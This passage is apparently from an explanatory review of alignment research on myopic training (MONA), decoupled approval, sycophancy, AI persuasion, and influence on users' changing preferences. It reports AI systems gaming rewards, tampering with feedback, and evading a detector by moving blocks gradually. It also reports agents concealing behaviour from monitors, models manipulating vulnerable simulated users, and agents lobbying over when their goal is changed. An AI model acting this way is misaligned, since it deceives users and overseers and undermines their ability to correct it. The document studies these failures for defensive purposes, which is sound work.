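The camera world shows a similar pattern. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often, but it also completed the task more reliably. Lengthening the horizon helped most when they added random errors to the approval, because the agent could make up for some of the overseer's mistakes. Even with large errors, they found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. When they changed the world so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. But a designer outside a toy world won't know how many steps the shortest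 hack takes, and would have to guess cautiously.

With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward, and a horizon of M steps doesn't rule out every hack longer than M. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91 because the option that looks best over two steps ends badly. An agent might also take the first steps of a long hack because those steps bring high reward in themselves, and the rest of the hack might then fall within its horizon. When M is greater than 1, the agent's present choice depends on what it will do at the next few steps, which depends on rewards further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues think this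 indirect influence is probably less harmful than optimising those rewards directly, but they can't predict its effects in detail.

### Giving up Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts at first took its move 37 in the second game for a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have given it a low rating, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

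The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange plan that reliably wins is a good plan. When the reward function is imperfect, a strange plan with a high reward may be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA discourages both. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected hack could do and how valuable the lost discoveries would have been.

Some of this loss can be avoided. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval of each action equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert from every state, whereas a perfect imitator could only match the expert. A MONA agent can also work faster and on a larger scale than any person, or propose a new strategy and explain why it should work.

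One reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions itself. The experiments offer some evidence against that idea. In the loan task, the agent and monitor started as the same model, and the agent's decisions still improved with training. But the agent also received a reward for each correct decision, so the improvement didn't come from the monitor's judgement alone.

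Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking through monitoring and correct the reward function before anything serious happened. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't fully trust the monitor. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. The loan agents illustrate this danger, although the accident with the reversed penalty shows that concealment can arise without any pressure from a monitor.

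This advice depends on hacks being rare and easy to find, and Farquhar and colleagues expected them to become more common and harder to find as systems improved. How much the method gives up then depends mainly on how good an overseer people can build. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied this by replacing the camera world's perfect overseer with a learned one. One simple statistical model estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the camera trick, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

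| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data released by the original researchers, and the third comes from Heath's own runs. With the learned overseer, the agent neither completed the task nor hacked about 88% of the time. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so its zero hacking rate is weak evidence of safety.

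It is also too early to attribute the poor performance to the learned overseer. Heath trained these agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each version once. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have found weaknesses in the overseer and started to hack. The result does show that MONA achieved its near-perfect score in this world with an overseer that already knew the value of every action, which nobody would have for a task worth automating.

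The published evidence for MONA on language models still seems to consist of the programming and loan tasks. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic tasks at the start, but struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work over many steps. The core team then moved on to other projects.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied a related question without using MONA. They trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of well-known gridworlds. In one world, a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, though the designers never want the agent to use it. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao then tried a training method that compares individual actions taken from the same state instead of whole episodes. The models still learned the shortcut, because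 they settled on it before discovering the safe route and so had no better action to compare it with. Scoring steps separately therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself if the scores still come from the flawed reward.

In another of their worlds, much would depend on the overseer. The agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, earning about 22 points on average and making almost no progress around the track. Since each crossing earns reward immediately, a one-step horizon would probably not stop this. An overseer would have to recognize that stepping back doesn't help the agent complete a lap, and penalize it enough to outweigh the appeal of the next crossing.

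## Does the pressure move onto the present approval signal?

A myopic agent gains nothing from tomorrow's rating, but under MONA's theorem it still has a control incentive on the present one. Suppose the agent in the ten-hour job writes a report every hour, and the user rates each report from 0 to 1. An honest report, which admits that some parts came out faulty, would get 0.6. A flattering one, which praises the user's plan and doesn't mention the faulty parts, would get 0.9. The agent flatters whether γ is 0, where it compares 0.9 with 0.6, or 1, where it compares 9 with 6 over the ten reports.

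Shortening the horizon can even make the agent less honest. Suppose flattery raises the rating of the first report by 0.3, but the user then discovers the faults and rates each of the other nine reports 0.1 lower, for a total loss of 0.9. An agent that counts the ratings from all ten hours reports honestly, while a myopic agent still flatters because it ignores the later loss.

Approval also carries more weight in a myopic design, because it replaces all later reward. In the machine example, an hour of ordinary work scored 1 + 9 = 10. If the agent instead spent that hour on a useless mock-up that the overseer mistook for the start of a real machine, it would score 0 + 11 = 11. Agents may also try to find out what earns a high score. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the main aim of agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be to learn how they were scored.

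A TI-ignoring agent has the same incentive if its instruction is to earn high ratings, but a direct learner doesn't, at least in principle, because flattery would make the rating less reliable evidence of what the user wants.

### What the overseer must already know

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a broader criticism by Ngo (2020), who questions the value of myopic optimisation. The criticism is that to train a capable agent without using later rewards, an overseer must estimate what each action will contribute to outcomes many steps away. In ordinary training, somebody only has to recognise a good outcome when it arrives. If an agent sends an email, for example, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding it, but the overseer of a myopic agent has to judge the email immediately.

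Write M(s, a) for the total score that a myopic agent receives for action a in state s, including both reward and approval. If the agent can't interfere with its feedback, its best behaviour is the same as that of an ordinary agent with the reward function

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Take the machine example with γ = 1. Building scores 11 in hour 1, and the best score after an hour of building is still 11, so R is 0. Working scores 10 and the best score afterwards is 9, so R is 1. The formula has recovered the actual hourly rewards.

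Every approval function corresponds to some reward function in this way. If the approval perfectly predicts future reward, the formula returns the original reward function with all its flaws. According to this argument, the designer still has to solve the original problem when designing the approval function.

The same reasoning applies to manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can do much to change the overseer's mind. The overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge whether the opening paragraph will help make it a bestseller. If the agent plans to include propaganda, a detailed enough prediction will include it too, and the overseer may fall for it and approve the opening. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but then the overseer couldn't reward plans that depend on details. Someone supervising the building of a rocket,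 for instance, may have to know months in advance which bolts it will need.

### Is one step easier to judge?

Defenders of myopic training reply that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one, while a small mistake in approval rarely will, because the overseer would have to approve every step of the plan. How much this requirement helps depends on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the overseer wrongly approves each with probability 10%. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer approves the whole plan one time in ten billion. If they all come from the same false belief about where the plan leads, the overseer approves it one time in ten. An overseer who scores each step by forecasting the final outcome is closer to the second case.

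But people don't always judge actions by forecasting outcomes. Most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, probably not because they have added up the consequences. Similarly, an overseer might disapprove of blocking a user's messages whatever outcome they forecast. A designer could put the same penalty into a reward function, but would have to think of it beforehand. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating its moves would have disapproved of the circling without having predicted it. Not having to anticipate bad behavior seems to be an advantage for tasks where people know what good work looks like. It helps less when the agent proposes an unfamiliar strategy, because the overseer must then rely mostly on a forecast.

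Defenders also hope to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by letting a person consult many copies of an AI system or hear two systems argue against each other. The agent could then surpass any human without surpassing its overseer. If this worked, it would answer much of the criticism, though these overseers, too, might judge better if they could see the results of actions.

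Farquhar and colleagues make a more modest claim for MONA. They say it can't solve sycophancy, but argue that single-step reward hacking is often easier to detect and prevent, provided designers shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. This fits the programs that listed the expected test answers, since anyone who read one could see the trick, but not the flattering report, which the user can read in full without learning about the faulty parts. Shortening a step may not help, because a step is easy to judge only if it contains the evidence needed to judge it.

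### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Even when an overseer judges well, the agent may be able to alter the rating before it reaches the training process. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the gain from doing so. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely.

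Write δ(s, k) for the overseer's true approval of action k in state s. The method's guarantees assume that the agent receives

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where s′ is the state that results from the action it carried out and c(s′) is the error in the rating. The error can depend on what the agent did, but it must be the same whichever action the agent asks about.

Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. An ordinary approval-trained agent asks about the action it has just taken, so it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent currently tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to its ratings whichever action it asks about, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5. If it tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. The average for working is always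 1 higher, so training pushes the agent towards working.

For policy-gradient methods, the proof takes a few lines. Each update is the rating multiplied by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make action k more likely. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the average update splits into

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

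The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. The rest is the average update of an agent with unaltered ratings.

Q-learning needs a correction because high ratings tend to coincide with questions about tampering, even though each pair of draws is independent. This happens because the agent goes through periods during training when it favours tampering, and it then both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making smaller updates for actions that the agent is more likely to ask about. They prove that the differences between the agent's learned values then converge to the differences in true approval. They also ran each method 100 times on a problem with the same numbers as the example above. The learned values favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the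 correction, 15 without it and none with ordinary approval.

The researchers then tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. The approval came from a network that they had trained on secure rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
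|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. The agent trained against a detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

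Myopic approval training without decoupling stopped agents from seeking out chances to tamper, but they still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. This is evidence against treating myopic and ordinary training as equivalent. The two are equivalent only if the agent can't influence its feedback. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering. These results are averages of only two training runs per method, and most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate.

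Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about errors is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings only of questions about themselves. Suppose an agent tampers with probability p, and tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering but nothing to ratings of working. If questions about tampering get an average rating of 10p and questions about working get 1, training favours tampering whenever p is above 10%. An agent that starts below 10% would on average learn to avoid tampering, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a guarantee may still hold if such actions are rare enough.

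The method also assumes that the approval is accurate. In the example of the two reports, the user prefers the flattering one even though nobody has altered a rating, so decoupled training would teach the agent to write it. A misleading report can also deceive the overseer even when the agent only asks about it, because the overseer has to read the report to rate it. By contrast, an overseer can rate the idea of moving a block without anybody moving it.

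### Answers that people like

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare single responses, then making responses like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this predictably leads to sycophancy, which they define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. Agreement pleases people immediately, but regret or damage to a relationship may appear weeks later, too late to affect the rating.

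OpenAI encountered the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Because these changes were made together, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

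The incident is more informative about detection. Every response was open to inspection, yet OpenAI's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring following the release. This partly supports Farquhar and colleagues, since OpenAI found and reversed a single-step failure quickly. But it found the failure by monitoring the model's behaviour across a huge number of conversations, after people rating single responses had rewarded that behaviour.

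One remedy is to reward models for longer-term outcomes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer a mode that rewards delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Both proposals would discourage flattering answers that the user later regrets. But if developers train the model on what users say months later, the model can also gain by changing what they will say. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

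For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues object to a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcome of each answer. They prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval signal and deal with flattery by other methods, such as better-equipped overseers. A designer therefore has to choose between judging responses immediately, which risks rewarding flattery that works at once, and waiting for outcomes, which risks rewarding influence that works slowly.

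### How much persuasion fits into one step?

This choice is harder because people can be influenced in a single step. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far one conversation could change people's views on British policy questions. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation, moved them by 8.3. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

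Gradual, covert persuasion had much less effect than one openly persuasive conversation in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

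If overseers respond the same way, a short horizon removes the incentive for the weaker kind of influence but not for the stronger kind. The comparison is not quite fair to gradual influence, though, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and may have said little about it. An agent that had learned over many weeks what worked on a particular person might do better.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of the reported effects outside such studies. These findings are reassuring about elections but less so about overseers, whose job is to read what the agent writes and score it. If ratings moved as far as opinions did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by 0.13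 on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent could make an action that deserves 0.55 score higher than one that deserves 0.65.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. It would be good for some of the pressure to move onto the present approval signal through persuasion, because an overseer ought to raise a rating after hearing a good reason. But an agent rewarded for approval gains just as much from a bad reason that the overseer accepts.

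Six exchanges also count as six steps under MONA's definition, since a step ends when the other person replies. Neither experiment measured the effect of a single message, which is probably smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that message length matters. Their AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI to about 51 words and a human writing speed, it did no better than coached debaters, but it still shifted opinions by almost 10 points in a conversation. A designer could limit an agent's messages to its overseer in the same way, though its explanations would be shorter.

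## Which of a person's changing wishes should an agent serve?

A good argument may change what an overseer wants as well as how they rate an action. An agent that works with somebody for long enough will probably influence how that person's wishes develop. The designs so far mostly treat an instruction as a setting that people edit. When the instruction expresses a person's wishes, the designer also has to decide whether past, present or future wishes count.

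*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It is unclear which of the two requests the assistant should follow. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant reminders to eat well. Alice would then end up content with a way of life that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

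### One reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add a variable θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything in the person that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the state of the world and the state of mind, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

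Each θ has its own reward function, so one action can receive different scores under the person's current, past and possible future reward functions. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the agent can follow it. Otherwise the designer has to choose which scores to add up.

Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways the person's cognitive state could develop, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every policy that is optimal for it does so.

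In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's wishes at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H, while showing conspiracy theories throughout yields −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing yields more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing conspiracy theories yields more over three (100 against 30) and over any longer period. Over ten steps it yields 800, although natural Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000.

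A standard agent in the ten-hour job adds up its rewards in the same way, and provokes the switch to a higher-reward task B for the same reason. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have nearly this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The case for converting Bob, if the numbers are right, is that his later enjoyment outweighs his early displeasure. This assumes that scores from different states of mind are comparable. A larger penalty from natural Bob, to reflect all the later steps at stake, wouldn't settle the matter, because conspiracy-minded Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

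Carroll and colleagues give another example that counts against real-time reward. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, they score inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction in both states, yet over ten steps inaction earns only 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 185. Influence earns more only because the influenced person gives both actions higher scores.

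An agent need not always side with the natural state of mind. The numbers in Bob's table also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana scores a nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana. No general formula can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The designer has to use some judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise.

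### The poet who hates being a poet

Scoring every step by the person's initial wishes removes an agent's reason to convert natural Bob. A current-instruction agent scores its plans this way when it first acts. A developer might end up with the same objective by modeling a person's wishes once and then training an agent to satisfy that model over long interactions.

An agent that keeps serving the wishes it first learned can lock a person into them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wishes, the system's best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he happened to recover, the system would convert him again, against his new wishes. A therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its client endorsed them at the start. Relearning the person's wishes from time to time may not help, since someone who is locked in may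 just ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial wishes can also lead an agent to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Judged by his initial wishes, the best policy is to make him a poet and push him to remain one, even though he then rates each step −10. In similar examples, the person's later dissatisfaction can be arbitrarily large.

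Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. The man valued poetry above happiness, so helping him to start seems defensible. Pushing him after he has come to hate it is harder to defend. A TI-ignoring agent would stop at that point, because it replans at each step using his present wishes. But by then it would already have made him a poet, and it would keep feeding conspiracy theories to Bob if he already believed them.

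### Incentive or side effect?

Under the causal definition from *Agent Incentives*, an agent that scores by initial wishes has no direct control incentive on the poet's later wishes. Those wishes don't enter its score, so no path leads from its actions through them to a reward. The change in his wishes is a side effect of his becoming a poet. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the agent does have an incentive, because every optimal policy changes what he wants. Their definition is so broad that even an agent rewarded only for behaving randomly has an incentive to change people if random behaviour happens to change them.

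The causal definition can also find an incentive where theirs doesn't. If a system that maximises real-time reward has two steps with Bob, its best policy is to do nothing, which by definition isn't influence, and collect 20. But if Bob became a conspiracy theorist after the first step without the initial penalty of 100, the system could show him conspiracy theories in the second step and collect 10 + 100 = 110. The system therefore has a control incentive on his state of mind, and would convert him if it found a way to do so with a small enough penalty.

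How much this difference matters depends on how harmful side effects are. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed leaving delicate variables out of an agent's calculations, compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be similarly fairly robust, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. If so, removing the control incentive removes most of the danger.

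Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings don't seem to be like this. They point to Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender, where users' preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. The poet is another counterexample, since writing poetry for a living makes him miserable whether or not anybody intended it. The causal definition is still useful for predicting what an agent will work towards, including by methods nobody has thought of. But a designer who wants to know what will happen to the user also has to look at side effects.

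The broader definition depends on what counts as an inactive system, which is often unclear. A recommender, for example, always has to show something. Studies of social media have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations and having no platform at all, and the same recommender could count as influential when compared with one of these but not another.

### How the horizon affects influence

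Researchers had disagreed about whether shorter horizons prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon, and one of their numerical examples shows all three. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving a person alone. For influencing them, it gets −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The person's wishes can't change until the second step.

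| Horizon | Total from leaving the person alone | Total from the influence plan | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Influence is impossible |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence no longer pays |

A short horizon can rule out influence that takes several steps, or leave too little time for the influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it. But it can also make an agent overlook later losses. An agent that looks ten steps ahead chooses the influence plan without counting the negative rewards that start at the thirteenth step.

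Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns whether influence pays. It covers a finite world without chance, where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after a change. Suppose that, for some positive number ε,

(average reward after the change) − (best average reward without the change) > ε,

where both averages are real-time rewards per step over an unlimited future. Then, for any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward brings about the change. The reason is that the cost of making the change is fixed, while the advantage keeps growing with the number of steps. If Bob's conversion were permanent, for example, the system would fall 110 behind in the first step and then gain 90 in each later step.

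The theorem doesn't give the length of this horizon in general, and it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. It would apply equally to a permanent version of Diana's change.

A misleading clickbait headline earns more reward now than ordinary news, but it makes the user lose trust in the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while one that looks at least two steps ahead and replans as it goes shows news. Here, as with the flattering report, the shortest horizon is the one that leads to manipulation.

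YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might let a recommender discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies. They also construct a world where an agent benefits from influence at every odd horizon but no even one. Such a world is unlikely in practice, but it shows that no general rule links horizon length to the incentive to influence.

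Language models can learn to influence users harmfully even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewarded the model for changing what users did between one rating and the next. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

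The researchers call that setting unrealistic because few people would react this way. But in simulated therapy conversations, the model still learned to encourage users to take drugs or act violently when only 2% of them gave good ratings for it. It recognised these vulnerable users from background information and treated the others properly. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Language models played all the users, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

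### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which are their own: constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. The first column below keeps their names.

| Objective | Which wishes score the agent's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wishes at each step | It favours converting Bob, who then gives high scores |
| Final reward | The person's wishes at the end | It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step |
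| Initial reward | The person's wishes at the start | It causes lock-in, and makes a poet of a man who will hate it |
| Natural shifts reward | The wishes the person would have had at each step with an inactive system | It still makes him a poet, and can't help people improve on how their wishes would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's wishes at each step, but the agent must not change how they develop | It rules out welcome influence and often leaves only inaction |
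| Myopic reward | The person's wishes now, counting only the present step | It favours clickbait and gives up planning |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and the agent may still lead the person away from those wishes |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes the person could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Language models are usually trained on ratings that people give after reading a response, when it may already have changed their minds. This resembles final reward and would reward the one-step persuasion discussed earlier. Natural shifts reward relies on the same kind of comparison as a counterfactual reward function. Privileged reward covers proposals to serve what a person would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly, but nobody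 can observe those wishes directly.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every θ the person could reach,

(expected total reward of the policy by R_θ) ≥ (expected total reward of inaction by R_θ).

Among the policies that pass this test, the agent chooses one for which no other passing policy scores better for one state of mind without scoring worse for another. It doesn't need to compare scores between states of mind. The test resembles a condition the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which is that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

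The test does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to become either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career.

For Bob, Diana and the poet, however, only inaction passes the test. The test forbids anything the person would dislike in any state of mind that the system could produce, even one the person would never have reached otherwise. For example, the system might also be able to show Bob accurate reporting that he would value in his natural state. The test forbids this if Bob would dislike the reporting once conspiracy-minded, even though he would become conspiracy-minded only if the system made him so. A system with more ways of changing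 people may therefore be allowed to do less. This restriction could be sensible for a system that might manipulate millions of users, but it is a poor fit for a tutor or a therapist, whose work is to change people.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this degree of caution or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable. They assume that the agent knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them, though in practice it would have to learn both. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

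### Limiting influence instead of choosing between wishes

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that protecting all of a person's possible wishes becomes trivial if nothing else is required. They would let a system influence people but limit how far it moves them from where a baseline policy would leave them. They also want changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed and acceptable to the person on reflection.

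Such a limit would let Diana's trainer give her a small push. But it would also permit an equally small one towards conspiracy theories, so the other conditions have to distinguish good influence from bad. Asking what somebody would accept on reflection partly brings back the original problem, because natural Bob and conspiracy-minded Bob might still disagree after reflecting.

Kanwal and Tran describe preferences in more detail than a single reward function does, distinguishing short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, all of which a person can have at once. On this view, Alice may want fast food and still be committed to her health. Her first request was also a wish about how the assistant should treat her later wishes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions don't score changes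 from one state of mind to another. They suggest extending the model to score these changes.

Even asking people what they want can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. This is a problem for direct learners, which treat answers as evidence of a fixed intended reward function. If the wording of a question helps form the preference, an agent that chooses the wording has some control over what it learns.

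That control could be commercially valuable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve the user. Checking only whether the system satisfies the user's present wishes wouldn't reveal this, because by then the user wants what the system provides.

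*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences are the right target at all, partly because a single utility scale may not be able to represent values that can't be compared. The poet's ambition and happiness may be such values. If so, adding up his scores would be a mistake whichever state of mind they came from, and a designer would need another way to decide when the assistant should stop encouraging him.

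## Can an agent be rewarded as if its goal would never be changed?

A designer may turn out to have chosen the wrong wishes to serve, and people then need to be able to replace the agent's goal. A TI-ignoring agent allows this because it leaves the change out of its forecast. A designer can get a similar result by adjusting the reward so that an agent that accepts a change scores as well as it would have if its goal had stayed the same.

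### Paying the agent for what it loses

Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule called utility indifference in 2010. As Carey summarises it, an agent that shuts down should receive whatever reward it would have expected if it had kept running. The rule also works for a change of task. In the ten-hour job, an agent on task A loses seven hours of reward from A if the switch message arrives after hour 3. If task B gives no reward, the rule adds 7 to the agent's total. If B gives 2 an hour, the agent will get 14 from B, so the rule subtracts 7. The agent therefore ends with 10 if it leaves the channel alone, whether or not the message comes, and with 9 if it spends an hour blocking or provoking the message.

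A reward of exactly 1 an hour for B had the same effect, but the designer had to find that figure in advance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows how sensitive an agent's behaviour can be to such a figure. In its simulation, an agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public presses a button that makes petrol cars reduce its reward. At any step, the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. When an electric car was worth 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it did not lobby.

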